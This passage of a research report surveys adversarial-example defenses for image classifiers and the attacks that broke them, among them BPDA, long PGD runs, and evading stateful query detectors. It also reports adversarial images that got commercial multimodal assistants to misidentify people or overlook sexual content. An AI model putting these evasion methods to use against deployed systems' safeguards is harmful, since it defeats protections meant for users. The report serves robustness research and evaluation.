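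Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. Training can't weaken those examples, so the network has to learn to classify them. They claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. They proved an upper limit on the error under a new attack, provided the attack isn't much stronger on average than those used in training. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 defense competition, and after they released it, most of the top entries in the final round built on it.

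The condition about stronger attacks mattered. Kannan and colleagues made adversarial examples on a network trained against multi-step attacks and tried them on an ensemble-trained network, whose accuracy fell from the reported 66.6% to 47.1%. Two of those colleagues, Kurakin and Goodfellow, were again attacking their own defense. The attack weakened the defense but didn't break it, because the network kept about 71% of its claimed robustness. The network's accuracy was 1.3% against attackers with full knowledge, but this doesn't count as a break because the designers had never claimed to stop them.

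### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues' own defense was meant to resist attackers with full knowledge. Kurakin and Goodfellow had by then developed several attacks, including a multi-step version of FGSM. The new method adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the raw scores, or logits, of a picture x and its adversarial version x′ differ:

L_train + λ · ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖²

Here L_train is the ordinary loss on both versions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat raw scores of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and gives the adversarial version 5 and 4. It labels both correctly, so ordinary adversarial training has little left to correct. Logit pairing adds a penalty of λ · (3² + 2²) = 13λ, which pushes the network to give both versions the same scores, not just the same label.

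Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. Their strongest multi-step attack took 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) published their break four months later in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first raised the number of attack steps in the designers' test code from 20 to 100, which reduced accuracy considerably. They then ran a standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

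Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered it near the original picture. An attacker needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but they still existed. This resembles the failure of one-step training. The penalty compares a picture only with the adversarial version that the training attack finds, so a network can reduce the penalty by making that attack less effective. The title of *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) suggests a similar diagnosis.

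Engstrom and colleagues also point out that Kannan and colleagues trained their defense against targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for testing on ImageNet, because confusing two similar dog breeds isn't very meaningful. But they had added that a defender has the harder task of resisting attacks that accept any wrong label. Kannan and colleagues applied the recommendation for attackers to building a defense.

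The designers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. Strictly speaking, the break applies only to the released models, but there is little reason to trust the unreleased ones either, because the original test stopped the attack at 10 steps.

### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy, Colin Raffel and Goodfellow based their defense, thermometer encoding, on Goodfellow's theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value now either has no effect or flips a digit, so the network's response is no longer smooth.

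PGD can't follow a gradient through these jumps, so the designers wrote their own attack for the encoded values. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this attack with encoding alone, and 80% when they also trained the network on examples from the attack. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues broke the defense with BPDA, the technique described earlier for rounding. They approximated each jump with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. Accuracy fell to 0% with encoding alone and to 30% with encoding and adversarial training. Adversarial training without encoding reaches about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They think the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

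In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, which had full access to the model, reduced it only to 80%. One-step training had shown the same warning sign, and Goodfellow had already co-written the paper that explained what such a gap means.

### Stateful detection

Carlini and Wagner had broken more defenses than almost anyone when they proposed one with Steven Chen in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They looked for signs that someone was creating an adversarial example instead of trying to recognize individual examples, which had gone badly for others.

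Their setting is an online service that returns only a label for each picture. An attacker can't compute a gradient there, so he estimates one by sending many slightly different versions of a picture and seeing which of them change the label. This produces long runs of similar queries. The detector looks for them like this:

1. A separate network turns each query into a short list of numbers. Its designers train it so that two similar pictures get nearby lists and two different pictures get lists at least a distance m apart.
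2. The service stores the lists for each user's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the k nearest stored lists and calculates their average distance from the new one.
4. If that average is below a threshold, the service reports an attack and cancels the account.

Chen and colleagues couldn't simply compare pixels, because a slight rotation changes many pixel values and lets an attacker avoid detection. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They measured security by the number of accounts an attacker would need, assuming each account costs something.

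Unlike most of the designers in this section, Chen and colleagues also invented a new type of attack against their own defense. In query blinding, the attacker alters each query so that it no longer resembles the others, but in a way that still lets him work out what he wanted to know from the answers. They found that the defense remained secure.

Ryan Feng and colleagues overcame this type of defense in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their attack first uses the detector's responses to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then chooses later queries accordingly. The designer can't simply make the detector stricter, because it would flag more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved limits on how many attacks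 such detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate.

Even the original threshold might be too strict. If each honest query has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a user who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of losing their account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

The detector also can't stop an attacker who makes an adversarial example on their own network and submits it once. To cover that case, Chen and colleagues combined the detector with ensemble adversarial training, a defense that Kannan and colleagues had weakened the year before.

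### Go programs

A team that included Tom Tseng trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, even though the adversary itself was a poor player. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses for Go programs: training on hand-built positions from the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

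Tseng and colleagues trained the new adversaries themselves and published the failures, without ever claiming robustness that someone else had to disprove. Go also seems an easier setting than images in one respect, because the rules define exactly which moves an attacker can make.

### How many of these defenses fell

| Defense | Earlier attack work by its designers | Original result | Attacked by | Later result |
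|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Attack that changes a few pixels | 0.45% attack success on digits, 5.11% on CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 100% attack success on both |
| One-step adversarial training | 2013 attack with Szegedy | 82.1% accuracy on digits under FGSM | Tramèr and colleagues | 1.5% accuracy for the ImageNet version, under stronger attacks |
| Ensemble adversarial training | FGSM, among others | 66.6% accuracy on ImageNet, black-box | Kannan and colleagues | 47.1% |
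| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | FGSM, among others | 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Athalye and colleagues | 30% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | FGSM and its multi-step version | 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet | Engstrom and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Stateful detection | Breaks of distillation and many others | Secure against query blinding | Feng and colleagues | Attackers can avoid detection |
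| Three defenses for Go programs | Adversary that beat KataGo | Some stopped the known attack | The same team | New adversaries beat all three |

Of the six image defenses, five were broken and the sixth, ensemble adversarial training, was less robust than claimed. Papernot and McDaniel also proposed deep k-nearest neighbors, which compares the network's internal representation of an image with those of similar training examples. Sitawarin and Wagner later attacked it. If their attack counts as a break, six of the seven defenses were broken.

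These cases are not independent, because they share authors. Goodfellow co-wrote four of the six image defenses in the table, so his preference for adversarial training accounts for much of the pattern. Kurakin worked on three of the six, counting the ImageNet version of one-step training, and Papernot and McDaniel on two.

The designers also had different kinds of attack experience. When Papernot's team proposed distillation and Goodfellow proposed one-step training, they had attacked only undefended networks, which almost any gradient attack can fool. Schneier meant harder targets when he asked what people had broken. Carlini and Wagner come much closer to his standard, and their defense lasted nearly four years, compared with eight months for distillation. But this is one case, and their attacker couldn't see the model's parameters, which makes defense easier.

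### Comparison with other people's defenses

A list of broken defenses can't show how often attack researchers' defenses break, because it leaves out the ones that held. A fairer comparison needs a set of defenses chosen without looking at the results. One such set, from the 2018 ICLR conference, consists of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested plus ensemble adversarial training, which they left out because its creators claimed only black-box robustness.

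At least three of those ten defenses had authors who had previously worked on attacks: thermometer encoding, ensemble adversarial training, and the detector based on distances to neighbouring examples. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the detector paper, had worked with Carlini and others on a 2017 attack that broke combinations of weak defenses.

| | Defenses | Broken, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with earlier attack work | 3 | 2 |
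| Other authors | 7 | 5 |

The two rates, 67% and 71%, are nearly the same, but reclassifying one case could change that. As noted earlier, Mądry and the detector are both hard to classify. If Mądry counts as an attack researcher, the rates become 50% (two of four) and 83% (five of six). With samples this small, the true difference could be large in either direction.

Almost everyone else's defenses failed too, including all ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 and all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. If nine out of ten defenses fail regardless of who designs them, failures by attack researchers are weak evidence about their ability. But they are still evidence that attack experience isn't enough to build a robust defense.

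These broken defenses also count against the prediction, drawn earlier from Schneier's argument, that skilled attackers will overestimate their own defenses less. Thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, and logit pairing's fell from 27.9% to 0.6%. PixelDefend, another of the ICLR defenses, claimed 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. The attack researchers' estimates don't look any more careful than PixelDefend's.

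The designers of cascade adversarial training, by contrast, tested it with the Carlini and Wagner attack and reported 16%, close to the 15% that Athalye and colleagues found. By using a strong attack from other researchers, they got a more accurate figure than Papernot did when he tested distillation with his own attack.

### Fame and open code

Well-known researchers' defenses probably also attract more attacks. Suppose each serious attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding a defense's flaw. The chance that the defense is recorded as broken then rises from 50% if one team tries to about 94% if four do. A famous researcher's defense could therefore look nearly twice as likely to fail as an equally flawed defense by someone unknown.

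Releasing code also makes a defense easier to attack, and a defense whose code stays private may never be attacked at all. Kannan and colleagues released their code and some trained models, and Engstrom and colleagues used both to show that the defense didn't work. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete source code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper.

Selection can explain why others found the flaws so quickly, but not why the defenses had them. Running more steps of PGD would have exposed the flaws in logit pairing before publication, and thermometer encoding's designers already had the 67% figure, which should have made them suspicious.

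## The defenses that held and who built them

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, name three approaches that have survived serious attacks. The team included Carlini, Tramèr, Croce and Hein. The approaches are:

- Adversarial training, described earlier.
- Certified training, which shapes a model so that a program can prove its answers don't change within the budget.
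- Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input.

Zhang and colleagues write that defenses without a proof have all ended up broken unless they used adversarial training. They tested a possible exception by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, which combines predictions from several layers of a network that sees noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. It scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, but its rule for combining the layers masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced that rule with a plain average while constructing the attack, averaged over the random noise and took more steps, and accuracy fell to 11%. They tested only 100 pictures, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of their attack that had let it exceed the perturbation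 budget.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole aim of robust training as one objective:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- S is the set of changes δ that the threat model permits.
- The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on picture x while the parameters θ stay fixed.
- E is the average over pictures, and the outer minimum is the choice of θ that makes this average as low as possible.

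For each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked pictures. Danskin's theorem implies that this step lowers the whole objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

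The quality of the inner attack matters because any attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. If the true maximum for a picture is 3 but the attack reaches only 0.2, training proceeds as if the picture were solved. Training can then lower the average loss by weakening the attack, as happened with the one-step ImageNet network described earlier. Mądry and colleagues saw the same with large budgets, where networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of changes FGSM makes and had no robustness against PGD. With small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds almost the same examples as PGD, and one step can be enough.

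Seven steps of PGD from a random starting point are much harder to defeat in this way. Because PGD reaches nearly the same loss from different starting points, a single run gives a good estimate of what other gradient attacks could achieve. The program therefore needs only one run each time a picture comes up, from a new starting point. The network also has to be large enough, because small ones trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label.

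Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack the models. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy under attack that RobustBench lists is still about 96% of the figure they reported. Their original results also passed a check that thermometer encoding had failed, which is that knowing the model should help the attacker. Seven-step examples made with the network's own gradients left 50.0% accuracy, while those made on a separately trained copy left 64.2%. On handwritten digits they reported 89.3%, the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks, rather than the 93.2% left by a single 40-step run.

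This defense relies on knowledge of attacks, since training consists largely of running one, but the attack was already public. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had used a multi-step version of FGSM that Mądry and colleagues call essentially the same as PGD. Those experienced attackers had not found that training against multi-step attacks made models resistant to those attacks. Zhang and colleagues count adversarial training among the ideas that researchers had tried before and wrongly dismissed. Mądry's team took its objective from robust optimization, a field it traces back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and used bigger networks. As explained earlier, Mądry himself is hard to classify as an attack researcher, but whether or not he is one, his team's advantage was not a better attack than other people had.

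### Certified training

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound. A program proves that no permitted change can raise the loss above this bound, and training lowers the bound, which limits the true maximum. Wong and Kolter published their method in 2018, and Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang published another the same year.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes two main ways to find a bound. Wong and Kolter, like Raghunathan's team, replace the attacker's problem with an easier one whose answer is never lower than the original's. Others start from the range of permitted inputs and calculate the range of values each layer of the network could produce.

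Ranges are simple to calculate but can be much too wide. Suppose a colour value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each pass it on unchanged, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The answer is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6) to 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). This extra width builds up over many layers, and in an ordinary network the final range is usually too wide to prove anything.

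Certified training favours networks for which the bounds stay narrow, which restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues quote a follow-up paper by Wong's team, which found that many weights in its networks became exactly zero. This probably partly explains why the certified CIFAR-10 model in this report's first table does so badly on unaltered pictures. Exact methods avoid the loose bounds, but in 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes.

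Wong and Kolter don't appear to have published an attack before this work, but Liang, who was on Raghunathan's team, had. In 2017 he and Robin Jia fooled programs that answer questions about a text by adding a distracting sentence to it. So an attack researcher did help build a defense that held, though adding sentences has little to do with bounding a loss. The bounds came from optimization theory. Published breaks seem to have mattered mainly as a motive, since Cohen and colleagues cite attacks by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye to explain why people wanted guarantees.

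### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f, even one that is easy to fool, and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is random noise that shifts each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so noisy copies of an attacked picture look much like noisy copies of the original, and the vote can't shift very far.

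To get a guarantee, suppose f labels a share pA of the noisy copies "cat" and gives each other label to at most a share pB. The attacker then changes the picture by δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm).

1. Consider every classifier that gives "cat" a share of at least pA around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, identifies the one that loses the most votes when the picture moves by δ. It answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else on the other.
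2. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share pA of it to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.
3. The attack moves the center of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share for "cat" can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) but no lower.
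4. By the same argument, another label's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. "Cat" still wins if the share in step 3 is larger than the share in step 4, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. An attack of length 1 could cut the vote for "cat" from 99% to 63%, but no further. If the original vote had been 80% to 20%, the radius would be only 0.42.

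The proof assumes nothing about how f works. R is also the largest bound that the votes alone can guarantee, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker guarantee with inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals.

In practice, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, a sample of that size can't certify a radius much larger than about 4σ, or 2 in the example above. Because f has to label noisy pictures well, they trained it on noisy pictures.

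Smoothing was the only certified defense that worked at the scale of ImageNet. On that dataset, their method certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered pictures. With more noise, it certified 12% at a radius of 3, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%.

A radius of 0.5 is small for such large pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each one by the smallest possible step, 1/255, gives a δ of length 1.52, three times the guaranteed radius. But an attacker who changes a thousand values by 3/255 each stays well within that radius.

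None of the three researchers appears to have published an attack before. If publications are a fair measure of breaking skill, smoothing is the clearest exception so far to the claim that only people with that skill can build a defense that holds. Cohen and colleagues did have to work out which classifier a given change would hurt most, which a defender of the claim could call an attacker's question, but they answered it with a lemma from 1933. The design fits Yudkowsky's description of deep security much better than his requirement that the builder be a breaker, because the guarantee depends on little more than the length of the change and properly random sampling.

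### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Smoothing works better if something removes the noise before the classifier sees the picture. Hadi Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with denoisers that they had trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion model trains on mixtures of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls as the noise increases. The defense works like this:

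1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion model whose noise level matches, which is where (1 − α)/α = σ².
3. Multiply the noisy picture by √α and denoise it in a single pass.
4. Label the result with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat this many times, count the labels, and use the formula of Cohen and colleagues to find the radius.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single pass gave better accuracy, probably because each extra step adds new noise and loses information about the original. They trained no new models for ImageNet, and the method takes fewer than 15 lines of code once both models are available.

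| Share of ImageNet pictures certified | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' denoisers | 33.0% | 14.0% | Not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% | 37.0% | 12.0% |
| Best earlier result | 57.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |

The gain at small radii is large, but not all of it comes from the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used an image classifier with 305 million parameters and models trained on extra data that the methods they compared against did not use. At a radius of 3, their defense was clearly worse than the best earlier one.

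This is the strongest case of experienced attackers building a defense that held. Carlini and Tramèr had broken dozens of defenses between them, but they took the proof from Cohen and colleagues, and they say the method needed no new technical ideas. Two of their co-authors, Kolter and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, had worked on certified defenses for years. Attack experience may have helped the team decide to rely on a proof, though that is a guess.

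The same year, another team proposed cleaning pictures with diffusion models, but gave no proof of robustness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested that defense and seven others that clean pictures before classification. They made adversarial examples on a ninth such defense, without access to the eight targets. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

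The two kinds of defense face different attacks, so the proof alone doesn't explain why the smoothed classifier held. On a picture with 150,528 values, changing every value by 4/255 gives a total change of length about 6, well beyond any radius in the table above. A smoothed classifier might also fail against a change that large. It held partly because Carlini and colleagues claimed robustness only to much smaller changes.

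### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training still gives the best results on the standard CIFAR-10 test, well ahead of certified defenses. RobustBench lists Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model at 59.53% robust accuracy, slightly below the 62.5% they had reported. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists two later models by Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind. Two 2023 papers, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* and *Robust Principles*, then each set a record before Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set the current one.

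| Year | Model | Robust accuracy | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | PGD during training |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 500,000 extra pictures |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | Larger network |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 66.10% | Synthetic pictures |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 70.69% | 50 million better synthetic pictures |
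| 2023 | *Robust Principles* | 71.07% | Different network design |
| 2024 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

The gains were 15 points in the first two years and 14 in the next five. Each entry changed several things at once, so nobody can divide the gains exactly between data, model size and training. The attack used in training hardly changed, so it can't explain much of the improvement. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used ten steps of the same size.

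Data seems to have mattered most in recent years. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model on synthetic images alone, and it scored 71.7%, higher than either record from 2023. Larger networks also helped, but only with enough images to train them. The first 2023 record came from a 267-million-parameter network. When Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, it scored 71.59%. Improvements to training, such as averaging the network's weights over time and using a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, account for some of the remaining gains.

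To find the right balance, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to five amounts of data, and fitted this formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better synthetic pictures lower both B and E. With good synthetic data, it is best to increase N and D at about the same rate, so with a hundred times the computing power, the network should be about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as many pictures. E causes the predicted ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier. The other two terms shrink slowly, which is why human-level performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations.

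The 2024 record has stood for more than two years. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to the record-holding network, seemed to beat it with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack using BPDA then cut that to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the added step. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still gives 75.28% and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

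### Builders and breakers

Some groups worked on both attacks and defenses, though not always in the order Schneier recommends. Matthias Hein published a robustness guarantee with Maksym Andriushchenko in 2017 and worked on certified training with Francesco Croce before he and Croce released AutoAttack in 2020. At DeepMind, Jonathan Uesato co-wrote a 2018 paper that Cohen and colleagues cite among the attacks that broke earlier defenses. He then worked on certified training and on adversarial training with unlabelled images, and he clearly counted as an attack researcher by the time he worked on Gowal's 2020 model, which held.

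| Defense | Builders | Earlier published attacks | Use of attack knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues | Hard to classify | Attack runs during training |
| Certified training | Wong and Kolter | None found | Mainly as a motive |
| Certified training | Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | Yes, on text | Mainly as a motive |
| Randomized smoothing | Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter | None found | Mainly as a motive |
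| Diffusion denoised smoothing | Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others | Yes, many | None needed for the proof |
| Large adversarially trained models | Gowal, Uesato and others | Yes | Attack runs during training |

Three of the six teams included attack researchers, two apparently didn't, and one is unclear. Six teams are too few to compare success rates, and they overlap, since Kolter belonged to three of them. The table also omits everyone who tried and failed. A defense with a proof counts as having held even if its guarantee is tiny, which favours people who prove theorems.

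RobustBench provides better evidence that the method matters more than the person using it. It lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of them adversarially trained, and Bunzel calculates an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, well above the original model by Mądry and colleagues. Many teams built these models. A team evidently doesn't need a history of breaking defenses to use a working method once it is public. Bartoldson, for example, had published a survey of ways to train networks with less computing power the year before setting the record. RobustBench leaves out defenses its attacks can't test reliably, so the list is weak evidence of how often new ideas succeed.

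### What robustness still costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Their best model also used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Smoothing moves much of the computation from training to use. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can make it decline more often.

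Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Researchers usually report a robust model's ordinary accuracy without saying what a comparable undefended model would achieve, so Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench:

| Pictures and budget | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Points behind similar undefended networks | Points behind the best undefended model |
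|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with similar networks is the fairer measure of how much accuracy the defense loses, because the best undefended models often have better designs or extra training data. It is still approximate, since Bunzel had to use figures from a related design for about half the models. Recent models lose less than these averages, but the record-holding model on CIFAR-10 still gets 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, more than twelve times as many as the best undefended model.

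CIFAR-10 is also an easy dataset. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, and the best robust accuracy there at 8/255 is 42.66%, according to RobustBench. Robustness also falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the following for a small network with PGD training on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
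|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 47% | 33% | 22% | 11% |

Random guessing would score 10%.

Training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others, which a real attacker is free to use. *Auto-ART* measured ten robust models under several kinds of limit, such as a cap on how much each colour value can change or on the total length of the change, and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

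Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained classifier often work on others, even when the networks have different designs. A company that keeps its robust model secret may therefore still be vulnerable to attack if a similar model is public.

Large models in everyday use remain vulnerable to much simpler attacks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Jie Zhang, Tramèr and two colleagues ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and showed the resulting pictures to commercial systems whose parameters they could not access, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get six systems to misidentify people or overlook sexual content, with success rates from 22% to 100% across systems and tasks. The technique dates from 2016, a year before Mądry and colleagues published their defense.

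## Whether the attack researchers' evaluation guidelines changed practice

Nearly every broken defense described so far had passed its designers' own tests. Attack researchers therefore tried to improve the tests too, mainly through guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019. The nine authors worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. Three of them, Goodfellow, Papernot and Alexey Kurakin, had co-written defenses that other people broke, while two others, Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, had co-written the adversarial training method that withstood attack.

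### Principles and checks

The central principle is that designers who have finished a defense should try as hard as they can to defeat it. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against older defenses. Designers should ask why their defense might stop an existing attack, then change the attack accordingly. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors only to show how weak some detectors were, and they regretted not making that clear.

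The guidelines also ask designers to release their code and trained models. The team that tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018 had spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

The guidelines include a checklist of 25 main items. Many of them compare two attacks, the first of which must be at least as strong as the second. If the first does worse than the second, the test is flawed, even if nobody has found the flaw yet.

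- An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Even at a budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey.
- Many small steps should beat a single step. If they don't, the attacker has probably set up the longer attack incorrectly.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, because an attacker who has the gradients is free to ignore them. If the attack without gradients wins, the defense is probably masking them.
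- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack had stopped too early. Few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000, and in some cases researchers have needed a million.
- A picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 pictures out of 100 and another fools it on 40 different ones. Each attack alone suggests 60% robust accuracy, but only 20 pictures survived both.

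Some of these checks would have flagged defenses described earlier. Adversarial logit pairing had withstood a ten-step attack but failed against a longer one, and thermometer encoding did worse against examples from another network than against its designers' own attack. Carlini and colleagues say they chose each item because it would have exposed several broken defenses they knew of. The list therefore fits past mistakes well, but they expected future designers to make different ones. In the first item, they tell researchers not to follow the list mindlessly. They also warn that a useless defense could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry's, fail at least one.

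### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even designers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their tests wrong. They blamed the need to tune an attack by hand for every new defense. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row and requires no tuning.

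Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the attack has stopped making progress. After halving it, they continue from the best picture found so far.

One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a new loss:

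DLR = −( Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a model scores a picture of a cat as 8 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 2 for "ship", the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss, so a defense can't hide its gradient just by inflating its scores, as defensive distillation had done. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

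The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so every run includes one of the comparisons the guidelines recommend.
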